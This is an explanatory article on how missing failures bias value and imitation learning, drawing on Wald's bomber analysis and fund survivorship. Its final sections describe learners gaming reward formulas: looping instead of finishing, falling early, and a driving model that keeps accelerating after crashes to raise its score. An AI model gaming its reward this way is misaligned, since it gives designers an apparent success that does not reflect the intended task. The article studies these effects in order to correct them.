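# Learning values from demonstration data truncated by catastrophic failures

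## How failures go missing from records of behaviour

Machine-learning methods that learn values from demonstrations infer goals from recorded behaviour. Engineers use them when a goal is easier to show than to write down. A driver can drive well, for example, without being able to state in numbers how they trade delay against risk. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the same reason for the whole field of imitation learning, that experts can demonstrate tasks they could not program.

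Catastrophic failures tend to be missing from recordings of behaviour because a crash ends the recording, a supervisor steps in before the crash, or someone throws the bad recording away afterwards. A method meant to learn what people avoid therefore gets few examples of it. Its errors depend on how the failures went missing and on what the method does with the remaining runs.

### Rewards and constraints inferred from behaviour

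The basic unit of data is a *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of states and actions in one episode of behaviour. If the episode is a car trip, a state might include the car's position, its speed and the surrounding traffic, and an action might be a turn of the steering wheel. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions.

The simplest way to use trajectories is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to output the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a *reward function*, a rule that scores states and actions, under which the observed behaviour would make sense. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but has no guidance at an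 intersection the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which the robot can apply to streets that appear in no demonstration. This is the main attraction of learning a reward, but the robot can apply a mistaken reward to new streets just as easily as a correct one.

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists measurable facts, such as minutes elapsed or stop signs passed. The method has to find the weights w. If the demonstrator is an expert, their policy should earn at least as much total reward on average as any other. Too many weights pass this test. Gammelli and colleagues point out that even w = 0 passes, because every policy then earns zero reward and is therefore optimal.

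So the methods need further assumptions. A common one, the *maximum entropy* model, is that the demonstrator is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this model to payment fraud and gives the fitting rule, which chooses the reward that makes the demonstrators' actual choices most probable. Under this model, when the demonstrator makes a single choice between two options worth V₁ and V₂, the log-odds of taking the first are β(V₁ − V₂), where β measures how decisive the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at a large β the demonstrator almost always takes the better option.

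Some of what people care about is hard to express as a sum of rewards. A *safety constraint* is a set of states or actions that the demonstrator must avoid regardless of reward, and *inverse constraint learning* infers such sets from behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this on a grid. Without constraints, an agent seeking the shortest path to a goal would go straight there, but the expert's path bends around a region in the middle. The method marks as forbidden the squares that its own path crosses and the expert's does not, plans a new path, and repeats until the two paths agree. Because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, these methods usually take the reward as given and infer only the constraint. The example doesn't require anyone to enter the forbidden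 region and come to harm, which is useful because records of such harm are scarce.

### Four ways a failure leaves the record

A failure often ends the episode. When a walking robot falls over, for example, the recording stops. Reinforcement-learning researchers use *termination* for any ending caused by something that happened in the episode, whether a fall, a crash or arrival at the goal. The data include the steps leading up to the fall but not the broken actuator or the week of repairs that followed. Unless the log marks the ending as a fall, a short failed run can look much like a short successful one.

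In other cases, somebody stops the episode before it ends in failure. Driving data is the clearest example. Collisions are rare on public roads, and *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that the drivers and safety operators who record the data resolve most conflicts before they escalate. The record therefore contains dangerous situations, but nearly all of them end safely. This is an instance of *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions about all cases from those that lasted long enough to enter the record.

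The same paper measured how such data affects driving *world models*, which generate video of what a car's camera would see next if the car followed a given path. The test used 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. Each model received the camera frame from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A model trained on a mixture of routine driving and real accident videos did so in 86%. When the existing models did not generate a collision, it was most often because the car left the path it was supposed to follow. In other scenes the vehicle ahead kept pace so that the gap never closed, and in one example from Vista a van disappeared.

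The new model had some advantages besides the accident videos. Its training put extra weight on the parts of the image around other road users, and the test scenes came from the same collection as its accident footage, though from a separate split. Familiarity with the footage cannot fully explain the difference, because on collision-free clips from that collection the new model generated a crash only 8% of the time (against 2% for the other two). The difference also affected the choice of actions in trials with a research van and a pedestrian dummy, where a selection procedure scored the futures that a model generated for braking and for driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the procedure chose braking at every decision point with the new model and at 30% of them with Vista.

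A *time limit* can also hide a failure. Here the episode ends because a preset length ran out, whatever was going on at the time. If a robot arm is slowly tipping a shelf and the recording stops after sixty seconds, the log holds a clean minute of work. Logs do not always distinguish this kind of ending from the others. In the robot dataset behind *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), for instance, a "done" flag marks the last frame of an episode, and a separate label carries whether the robot succeeded. Without the second label a user of the data would know only that the recording stopped. (How to score an episode that a time limit has cut short is a practical problem in language-model training.)

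Finally, someone may delete the episode. This is often deliberate, and it is a sensible first step if the aim is to copy good behaviour. Gammelli and colleagues describe a standard way to improve behaviour cloning, which is to rank the trajectories by total reward and train only on the top few per cent. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) explains that people hesitate to include failures because failed and successful trajectories follow different patterns of action, and mixing them can destabilise training. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, reports that earlier training pipelines largely kept successful and carefully curated demonstrations, although some recent work suggests that weaker trajectories can be useful if their quality is made explicit to the model.

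*Rollout then Recycle* provides a rare measure of how much a success filter could remove, because its dataset kept every run. Seven policies on twelve tasks produced 3,118 runs, of which 724 succeeded, 106 were suboptimal and 2,288 failed. A filter that kept only successes would have discarded 77% of the runs. That figure describes robot policies under test and should not be used as an estimate for human demonstrators, who fail less. All 600 human demonstrations in the dataset are labelled "successful", as demonstrations given to a learner usually are.

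A model trained only on successes has no examples of what to do once something goes wrong. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that one such driving model often kept accelerating after a collision in the CARLA simulator and hit something else. This could improve its overall score, because the car sometimes broke free and resumed its route.

### Censored episodes, deleted episodes and hazard

Statisticians who study survival times distinguish two ways data can be missing. A *censored episode* is one whose beginning is recorded but whose later course is not. A *deleted episode* is missing from the dataset altogether. Statisticians call the second case "truncation", but reinforcement-learning software uses that word for time limits.

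Whether data counts as censored depends on what the analyst wants to know. If a log labels each fall but stops recording when it happens, it can still be used to estimate how often robots fall. It is censored for an analyst estimating how bad falls are, because everything after the last frame is missing.

Mishandling the two kinds of gap can produce errors in opposite directions. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024) show this in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, using simulated patients whose true median survival time is 25. In the first simulation, about 31% of the patients drop out of observation before the event. An analyst who excludes them gets a median of 22, because people who live longer have more time to drop out. The standard Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each patient as at risk only while under observation, gives 25.1. In the second simulation, 42% of the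 patients never enter the registry because the event happened before their observation could begin. An analyst who ignores this overestimates survival times. Analysts using ordinary regression nonetheless usually discard incomplete cases, according to *DeepSurv*, a paper on neural networks for survival data.

The *hazard* makes censoring manageable. It is the chance that an event happens at the next moment given that it has not happened yet. If T is the time of the event, the hazard at time t is the limit of Pr(t ≤ T < t + δ | T ≥ t)/δ as δ shrinks to zero. If a robot needs 5 minutes to cross a loading bay, crashes on 10% of its crossings, and faces the same danger throughout, its hazard is about 2.1% per minute.

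Now suppose that a time limit stops every recording after 3 minutes. Of 1,000 crossings, about 61 crash within the limit, and an analyst who counts the rest as safe will estimate the risk at 6%. But those 61 crashes happened in about 2,907 minutes of recorded driving, which is again 2.1% per minute. Carrying that rate forward to 5 minutes gives the correct risk of 10%, provided the last two minutes are as dangerous as the first three. Deleting the crashed runs instead would leave a log with zero crashes in thousands of minutes, and any crash rate calculated from that log would be zero.

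### When the gap depends on what it hides

The repair for the 3-minute limit works because the limit cuts episodes off regardless of danger. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines this condition for trajectories that break off and never resume. Data are *missing at random* if, given everything recorded up to step t, whether step t + 1 is missing is independent of the state and reward at that step. Otherwise the missingness is informative, and for episodes that break off this is called *informative censoring*. The paper gives the example of film ratings. If people rate only the films they enjoy, the data may contain only five-star ratings for both comedy and horror, and a recommender will treat the two genres as equally popular.

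"Missing at random" is easy to misread, because it allows the gaps to be very lopsided. Suppose a supervisor stops the robot in the loading bay whenever she hears the wheels grinding, and that she catches eight of every ten impending crashes this way. If the log has no sound channel, the runs she stopped look like any others. The analyst who repeats the calculation above will get a hazard of about 0.4% per minute, a fifth of the true figure. If the log does record the grinding, and she sometimes lets a grinding robot carry on, the analyst can compare like with like, and the same stops become missing at random. (Her stops also prevent the crashes they anticipate, which makes stopping and crashing *competing risks*, a complication that matters for safety drivers.)

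Whether a gap is informative depends partly on what else the engineers chose to record. Wang and colleagues note that the observed data alone cannot show which kind of missingness is present, so analysts have to argue the point from knowledge of the setting. The one exception in their framework is when the current state and action fully determine what comes next. The gap then cannot depend on anything else, and informative missingness reduces to the harmless kind. Crashes are seldom that predictable. Deleting every run that crashed makes missingness about as informative as it can get, since the hidden outcome alone determines which runs disappear.

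Inverse reinforcement learning methods for incomplete trajectories cannot be assumed to cover this case. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) is motivated by vehicles that lose their GPS signal for part of a trip. Suppose a taxi loses its signal on road A and reappears on road B. A large network has too many possible routes between them to list, so the method solves a system of linear equations to find the total probability of getting from A to B under the current guess at the reward. It then adjusts the reward to make the observed trips, gaps included, as probable as possible. The number of systems to solve does not grow with the number of gaps.

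They tested the method on 1,832 taxi trajectories in a network of 7,288 road links. For each trip, they removed a random stretch of consecutive links but kept the origin and destination. When the chance of losing a link was below 0.4, the way they handled the gaps made little difference. As the chance rose to 0.9, the new method recovered the reward clearly better than training on the connected pieces alone. An older approach that filled the gaps with a limited set of candidate routes did worse than ignoring the gaps, because long gaps have too many possible routes for a small set to cover.

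These are good results for lost GPS signals. But every taxi in the test arrived, the missing stretches were random, and the points on both sides of each gap were recorded. When a robot crashes in the loading bay, the record has a point before the gap but none after it. One could add an artificial end state called "crashed" and use it as the second point, provided the log records that a crash occurred. If the run was deleted, both points are missing.

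### A courier robot and a loading bay

An invented example shows how missing failures affect a learner. Human operators choose one of two routes for each of a courier robot's deliveries. The route through the loading bay takes 5 minutes and has a 10% risk of a crash. The other takes 10 minutes and is safe. Each minute reduces the reward by 1 and a crash reduces it by 100, so the expected reward is −5 − 0.1 × 100 = −15 for the loading bay and −10 for the safe route.

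The operators know these values and choose by the noisy rule described earlier, with β = 0.2. The log-odds of choosing the bay are 0.2 × (−15 + 10) = −1, which corresponds to a probability of about 27%. Over 1,000 deliveries, they take the bay about 269 times and the safe route about 731 times. About 27 of the bay runs end in a crash, and the staff delete those from the log. The log then contains 242 bay runs and 731 safe-route runs, all of which ended well.

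The first case is a learner that infers values from choices, as inverse reinforcement learning does, and already knows β and the value lost per minute. The recorded log-odds of choosing the bay are ln(242/731) ≈ −1.105, and dividing by β = 0.2 gives a difference in value of about −5.5. On time alone, the bay should be ahead by 5. Because the data contain no crashes that could explain the discrepancy, the learner assigns a penalty of about 10.5 to the bay itself.

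That answer works well for predicting what operators do at this bay, but it goes wrong when something changes. If the company fences off the forklifts and the bay becomes safe, the learner will still value it at −15.5 and send the robot the long way round, wasting 5 minutes on each delivery. If the robot moves to a building with a 5-minute corridor just as dangerous as the old bay, the learner will send it through the corridor, because it has no penalty for corridors, and the robot will crash on one run in ten.

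A learner that ignores the operators' choices and compares recorded outcomes prefers the bay, whereas the operators preferred the safe route. It does so because each surviving bay run scored −5 and each safe-route run scored −10. The table compares the two learners, with the safe alternative worth −10 throughout and unfamiliar routes scored only on their minutes.

| Route | True value | Value inferred from choices | Value from recorded outcomes |
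|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay as it was | −15 | −15.5 | −5 |
| Loading bay made safe | −5 | −15.5 | −5 |
| Equally dangerous corridor elsewhere | −15 | −5 | −5 |

The skewed counts, 242 bay runs where there should be 269, are a minor factor in the first learner's trouble. With nothing deleted, the log-odds would be exactly −1 and the penalty exactly 10. In general, deleting a fraction p of the bay runs raises the penalty by −ln(1 − p)/β, which here is 0.105/0.2, or about 0.5. Inverse probability weighting, which counts each observed case more heavily the less likely it was to be observed, would restore the count to 269 and remove the extra 0.5 from the penalty, but it would not restore the missing crashes to the log.

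The other 10 points correctly measure how much the operators disliked the bay, but the learner assigns them to the bay itself instead of to the crashes. Had the crashes stayed in the log, the learner could have estimated a 10% crash rate and explained the same choices by a penalty of 10/0.1 = 100 per crash. That reward gives the right answer for the safe bay and for the corridor. Even with a complete log, the learner cannot tell a penalty of 10 on the place from a penalty of 100 per crash using choices at a single bay. It also needs data from a second location with a different crash rate, or an assumption that places do not matter in themselves. But with the crashes deleted, the learner estimates a crash rate of zero, so no crash penalty of any size can explain the operators' choices.

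The deletion adds only half a point partly because these operators are fairly decisive. If β were 0.02 instead of 0.2, they would choose almost at random between the routes, and the same deletion would add about 5.3 to a true penalty of 10. When people's preferences only weakly affect their choices, losing a modest number of runs can greatly distort the inferred values.

It also matters how the crashed runs go missing. Suppose the staff keep them, but the log stops at the moment of impact, 3 minutes in, without marking the crash. The counts are then complete, and the first learner's penalty drops back to exactly 10, still attached to the bay. The second learner does slightly worse than before, because it treats the 27 crashes as unusually quick deliveries that score −3, which raises its average for the bay from −5 to −4.8. If the log labels those endings as crashes, the first learner can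 infer how bad a crash is from how strongly the operators avoided the bay. The second learner can count the crashes, but it needs another source for how bad they are.

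## Judging danger from surviving bombers and investment funds

Deleting the crashed runs left the courier company with no crashes to count. Statisticians had a similar problem during the Second World War, when they tried to use the aircraft that came back to judge the danger of enemy fire. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote eight memoranda on the problem in about 1943. He had important information that the courier's log lacks, because the military knew how many aircraft it had sent out and therefore how many were missing.

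The Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, reprinted the memoranda in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They survived by luck. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman writes that a former member of the group found a box of its papers while moving house, and that the colleague who sorted it kept only Wald's. Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego published a guide to the memoranda in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1984. The Center's notice for the reprint mentions analyses of data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars, so the method had stayed in use.

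### Estimating the danger of a hit

Wald knew how many aircraft were sent into combat and how many hits each returning aircraft had taken. He wanted to estimate q, the probability that an aircraft survives a hit. He could not do this from the returning aircraft alone, because they had survived every hit they took.

His shorter derivation imagines that the enemy fires dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage. Every aircraft would then return, and a simple count would give b_j, the share of aircraft that take exactly j hits. With real bullets, an aircraft due to take j hits returns only if it survives all of them. If every hit is equally dangerous, this has probability q^j. The share of aircraft that actually return with j hits is therefore a_j = b_j q^j, which means that b_j = a_j/q^j. Aircraft that take no hits all return, so b_0 = a_0. Since the b's must add up to 1,

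a_1/q + a_2/q² + … + a_n/qⁿ = 1 − a_0,

where n is the largest number of hits on any returning aircraft. Everything here is known except q. The left side grows steadily as q falls from 1 towards 0, so only one value fits. In effect, each aircraft that returns with j hits stands for 1/q^j aircraft that took the same fire. This is inverse probability weighting, except that Wald had to get the probabilities out of the same equation.

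In his first example, 400 aircraft go out and 320 return without a hit. Another 32, 20, 4, 2 and 2 return with one, two, three, four and five hits, and 20 are lost. The equation becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20,

and its solution is q = 0.851. A hit brings down an aircraft about 15% of the time. Dividing each count by the matching power of q shows where the 20 missing aircraft belong.

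| Hits | Returned | Estimated total due to take that many hits | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The last column sorts the lost aircraft by the number of hits they would have taken had they stayed in the air, though many went down after fewer hits. Wald calculated that the first hit brought down about 12 of the 20 lost aircraft, or 3% of all the aircraft sent out.

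The result can be checked by calculating it as a hazard rate, measured per hit instead of per minute. The returning aircraft had taken 102 hits. By Wald's figures, the lost aircraft took about 12 hits in total before the 20 that downed them. So 20 of roughly 134 hits were fatal, or 15%.

The method depends heavily on the number of losses. An analyst who treated the 380 returning aircraft as the whole force would get q = 1 from the same equation and conclude that hits are harmless. If 40 aircraft had been lost instead of 20, and the same 380 had returned with the same holes, q would be about 0.76.

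### What the estimate assumes

The first assumption is that every loss is due to enemy fire. Casselman points out that mechanical failure caused some of the war's fatalities. Suppose that 5 of the 20 missing aircraft had broken down without taking a hit. The calculation should then exclude those five, which gives q ≈ 0.88 and lowers the estimated danger of a hit from 15% to 12%. Breakdowns and enemy fire are competing risks, and the number of missing aircraft doesn't show how many were lost to each.

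Wald also assumed that later hits are no more dangerous than the first, then relaxed this assumption. If we know only that later hits are at least as dangerous as earlier ones, the data give a worst case instead of a single answer. For the same 400 aircraft, the chance of surviving two hits is at least 72%, almost the same as under the simpler assumption. For five hits, the worst case is 9%, compared with 45% if all hits are equally dangerous. The estimate therefore depends little on this assumption for lightly damaged aircraft, but almost entirely on it for badly damaged ones.

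In another example he assumed that the chance of surviving each hit is between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the previous one. This gave ranges of 84% to 97% for surviving one hit and 9% to 15% for surviving five. Fe (2022), in *Gone with the Planes*, connects these ranges to what economists now call partial identification, which means reporting every value that the data and stated assumptions allow when they do not determine a single value.

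A less obvious assumption is that no number of hits is certain to be fatal. If a sixth hit always brought an aircraft down, no aircraft would return with six holes, and the equation would attribute those losses to fewer hits. As with the courier's deleted crashes, reweighting cannot recover an outcome that never appears in the record.

Finally, the early memoranda leave out chance variation. In an example with 500 aircraft and 25 losses, Wald allowed for it and got a best estimate for q of 0.85, with 95% confidence limits of 0.80 and 0.91. Even if all the other assumptions hold, then, a hit could be fatal from 9% to 20% of the time.

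### Which part of the aircraft is vulnerable

To decide where armour should go, one needs a separate q for each part. Let γ(i) be the share of all hits that land on part i, including hits on aircraft that never return, and let q(i) be the chance of surviving one there. The share of *survived* hits that are on part i is then δ(i) = γ(i)q(i)/q. Analysts can count δ(i) on the returning aircraft, so if they know γ(i) they can solve for

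q(i) = q × δ(i)/γ(i).

Wald illustrated this with another hypothetical mission, in which 359 of 400 aircraft return with a total of 202 hits and q is again about 0.85. He took γ(i) to be part i's share of the area exposed to fire.

| Part | Share of exposed area | Hits on returning aircraft | Share of those hits | Chance that a hit is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
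| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

The engines make up 27% of the target but have only 19% of the holes, because many of the aircraft hit there did not come back. Engine hits caused about 70% of the losses and fuselage hits about 12%, even though the fuselage has the most holes. These estimates come from multiplying each part's share of hits by the chance that such a hit is fatal.

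γ(i) cannot be estimated from the survivors alone. Wald gives the example of an aircraft with two parts, where every hole on the returning aircraft is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second part, or a hit there may always be fatal, and both explanations predict the same returning aircraft. To estimate γ(i), he suggests using the known spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where they land. Without either, he can still find a worst case for one part by assuming that the others are invulnerable and that hits to this part caused every loss.

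The last memorandum also distinguishes between enemy weapons. In its invented data, anti-aircraft fire from the ground makes 294 of the 399 hits on returning aircraft, and 20-mm cannon only 50. But a cannon hit is fatal about 17% of the time, and a hit from the ground less than 5%. The calculation also has to assume that the toughest part of the aircraft is about equally safe from each weapon. Wald thought the error from this assumption was "perhaps not serious", though he gave no data to test it.

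### The anecdote and the red dots

Casselman looked for evidence of the popular story, in which officers want to armour the parts of the aircraft with the most holes and Wald tells them to armour the parts with none, and found very little. Wald's memoranda are mostly algebra and contain no such confrontation. The closest they come to advice is a remark that the final table of vulnerabilities could help in placing armour.

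A 1980 account by W. Allen Wallis, another member of the group, gives some support to the story's outline. Wallis wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald, he said, assumed on good evidence that hits in combat were evenly spread, and used that assumption to work out how vulnerable each part was. So the disagreement about armour may well have been real, but Wallis does not describe a meeting or record what the military did next.

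The familiar picture of an aircraft covered in red dots came much later. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a web designer who plotted "fictitious red dots" on the outline of a commercial aircraft in about 2005 for a talk on problem solving. A Wikipedia editor added a version with a different aircraft in 2016. Both versions put dots between the engines, an area that German training posters from 1943 marked as the most vulnerable part of American bombers.

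The picture also exaggerates the effect. It shows no hits on the engines, which suggests that an engine hit is always fatal. The online note *The famous survivorship bias image is a "loose reconstruction"* contrasts this with Wald's hypothetical figures, in which even a 20-mm cannon hit on an engine destroys the aircraft only about half the time.

To judge how vulnerable a part is, one has to compare its holes with the number of hits expected if every aircraft returned, because a small part will have few holes whether or not it is vulnerable. In Wald's own example, the fuel system has the fewest holes, at 31, but the engines are much more vulnerable, so the advice to armour wherever there are few holes doesn't work.

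### Investment funds that disappear

Investment funds that do badly tend to close or merge into other funds. A database of funds that exist today leaves them out, so an investor who uses it to compare strategies may draw the wrong conclusion about risk.

Suppose two investment strategies both return zero on average. Each year the risky one returns +30% or −30% with equal probability, and the cautious one returns +5% or −5%. If a database deletes every result below −20%, the risky strategy appears to average +30%, while the cautious one still averages zero. If the risky strategy lost 60% in its bad years instead of 30%, its true average would fall to −15%, but its recorded average would still be +30%.

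Knowing how many results are missing helps less here than it did for Wald, because every missing aircraft had the same outcome, while a missing return could be anywhere from −20% down to −100%. An investor who knew the cut-off and that half the risky results had been deleted could conclude only that the true average lay between −35% and +5%. That range rules out the recorded average of +30% but doesn't show which strategy is better.

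Leaving failed funds out of the data can also make luck look like skill. One common test of skill is *performance persistence*, the tendency of funds that did well in one period to do well in the next. In *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992) found that when some funds' returns vary more than others', leaving out the failures creates an appearance of persistence. Their numerical examples showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence for persistence that other researchers had reported.

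The two strategies show how this happens. Suppose that 100 funds follow each strategy for two years and that a single year below −20% removes a fund's entire history. All 100 cautious funds remain, but only 25 risky ones do, each of which gained 30% in both years. The 75 funds that made a gain in the first year average +10% in the second, and the 50 that made a loss average zero, even though nobody has any skill. A fund with a good first year is more likely to be one of the risky ones, and the risky funds still in the database must have had a good second year too.

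The result depends on the rule for removing funds. Suppose instead that a fund disappears only if it loses more than 20% over the two years together. This removes only the 25 risky funds that had two bad years. The remaining risky funds that lost money in the first year all recovered in the second, so first-year losers now average +10% in the second year and first-year winners average zero. The same returns now appear to show reversal instead of persistence. Carpenter and Lynch (1999) simulated the standard tests in *Survivorship bias and attrition effects in measures of performance persistence* and found false reversals when survival depended on performance over several periods, even though some funds were riskier than others.

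Real American funds seem closer to the second case. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) cites evidence that their survival depends on several years of results, and finds that restricting the data to survivors weakens the evidence for persistence. Brown and colleagues were right that deletion can create the appearance of persistence, but it probably doesn't explain the persistence observed in these funds. An analyst who knew that failures were missing, but not the rule that removed them, could easily have corrected in the wrong direction.

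Carhart and colleagues also measured how much the missing funds inflate average returns. The bias was only 0.07% a year in one-year samples but rose to 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. One per cent a year compounds to about 16% over 15 years. They explain that when funds close after several bad years, a longer sample usually gives a larger bias, so collecting a longer history of the surviving funds would increase the bias.

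The most direct way to correct for missing funds is to find out what happened to them. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. This takes more work than reweighting the survivors, but it doesn't require guessing why funds disappeared.

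Even with complete records, the method of averaging matters. Suppose 100 risky funds each have an equal chance of gaining or losing 30% in a year, each closes after its first loss, and every result is kept. Over two years, 50 funds are expected to average −30%, 25 to average zero and 25 to average +30%. The mean of these fund averages is −7.5%, although the strategy's true average is zero, because a fund that closed after one bad year counts as much as a fund with two years of results. Averaging over all 150 yearly results instead gives zero.

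## Imitation learning in simulators where falling ends the episode

Elton and colleagues could trace what investors received when a fund disappeared, but a simulated robot's fall usually leaves no later outcomes to trace, because the simulator stops and starts a new episode. The learning algorithm must still assign a value to the steps that never took place, and most software uses zero. An engineer who writes the reward function by hand can allow for this. But in imitation learning, the program learns the reward from demonstrations, and whether zero is a good or bad score depends on a formula that has nothing to do with those demonstrations. The learner can then come to value prolonging the episode, or ending it early, regardless of what the expert did.

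Simulators end episodes early to save computation. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which trains simulated animals to copy recorded movements, ends an episode once the body strays too far from the recording, because the training data would otherwise fill up with states from which the animal cannot recover.

### Turning a classifier into a reward

Engineers often train such robots by *adversarial imitation learning*, which sets two neural networks against each other. One is the policy that controls the robot. The other is the *discriminator*, D, which takes a state and an action and estimates the probability that the step came from the expert. In GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, training repeats a cycle:

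1. The policy runs in the simulator, and the program records its steps.
2. The discriminator trains to tell these steps from the expert's.
3. Each of the policy's steps earns a reward that rises with D.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

If a step makes up a share p_E of the expert's steps and p_L of the learner's, the best possible discriminator gives it D = p_E/(p_E + p_L). A step that only the learner takes gets 0. If the learner copies the expert perfectly, D is 0.5 everywhere. (The original convention was the other way round, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, so some papers swap D and 1 − D in every formula.)

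The third step of the cycle needs a formula that converts D into a reward. There are three common ones.

| Reward | Possible values | Value at perfect imitation | A reward of zero means |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | +0.69 | Certainly the learner (D = 0) |
| log D | Never positive | −0.69 | Certainly the expert (D = 1) |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either sign | 0 | Could be either (D = 0.5) |

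All three rise with D, so all three favour steps that look like the expert's. They differ in how they treat the end of an episode, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out. Once the episode is over, every later step implicitly scores zero. With −log(1 − D), zero is the worst possible score, so it always pays to keep the episode going. With log D, zero is the best possible score, and ending the episode beats even flawless imitation, which still costs something at every step. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the first problem *survival bias* and the second *termination bias*. (Survival bias is a preference for long episodes, and should not be confused with survivorship bias.)

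Better demonstrations do not remove either bias. Even at perfect imitation, the first formula gives a reward of 0.69 for every extra step and the second gives −0.69. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, an episode that never ends is worth about +69 under the first formula and −69 under the second.

Suppose a walking robot is still clumsy, so that D is 0.1 at each step. Under log D, each step brings a penalty of 2.3, and falling over after 10 steps limits the total penalty to about 22. Walking on indefinitely would bring a total penalty of 69 even if the robot could suddenly walk exactly like the expert, so it scores better by falling over.

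The constant part of the reward matters here because the policy can influence how long its episodes last. If every episode had the same length, the constant would add the same amount to each total and make no difference.

### Why looping beats the expert's path

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with a task that has three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A learner might instead return once from the middle to the start before reaching the goal.

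Half of the expert's steps go from start to middle and half from middle to goal. For the learner, half go from start to middle, a quarter go back, and a quarter go from middle to goal. The best discriminator therefore assigns 1/2 to the step from start to middle, 2/3 to the step into the goal, and 0 to the step back. Under −log(1 − D), the rewards for these steps are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the two paths earn:

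- expert's path: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.781
- path with a loop: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.438

The detour's total reward is 37% higher than that of copying the expert. (The paper gives the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. These make the totals 1.059 for the detour and 0.773 for copying the expert, and the comparison is the same.) The expert's path would have the higher total only if the reward for the step from start to middle were less than about 2% of the reward for the step into the goal, but it is 63%.

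The discriminator adjusts as the learner loops more, but far too slowly. If the learner makes n detours per episode, the reward for entering the goal rises to ln(n + 2), while the reward for stepping from start to middle stays at 0.693 because that step still makes up half of the learner's steps. Finishing becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds about 34.5, which takes roughly 10¹⁵ detours per episode.

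Jena and colleagues give a more general version. They assume an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action and zero for any other. A robot one step from the goal can finish and receive R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever and receive γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. The second return is larger whenever γ is above 0.618, and about 50 times larger when γ is 0.99.

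### A third of expert performance without demonstrations

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, and its episodes end when it gets into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was always 0.69. The robot still reached a true reward of around 1,000 without seeing any demonstrations, which is about a third of the expert's level and better than behaviour cloning. It could learn only to avoid the poses that end an episode. A score of 1,000 on Hopper is therefore no evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from an expert.

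The same positive reward failed on two tasks that the expert finished quickly. In one, a simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach one of three blocks in as few frames as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. Given 600 of them, the learner using this reward completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

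Implementations of the same algorithm can also be biased in opposite directions, some toward longer episodes and others toward shorter ones. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks in which an agent either moves back and forth until a ten-step limit or ends the episode early. Each step gives a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. All the learners had demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert when the reward was +1 and did worse than random when it was −1. A third implementation did the reverse. A researcher who compared two of these implementations on Hopper might therefore conclude that one was better at imitation, when the main difference was the sign of the rewards they gave the agent.

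### Learning a reward for what comes after the end

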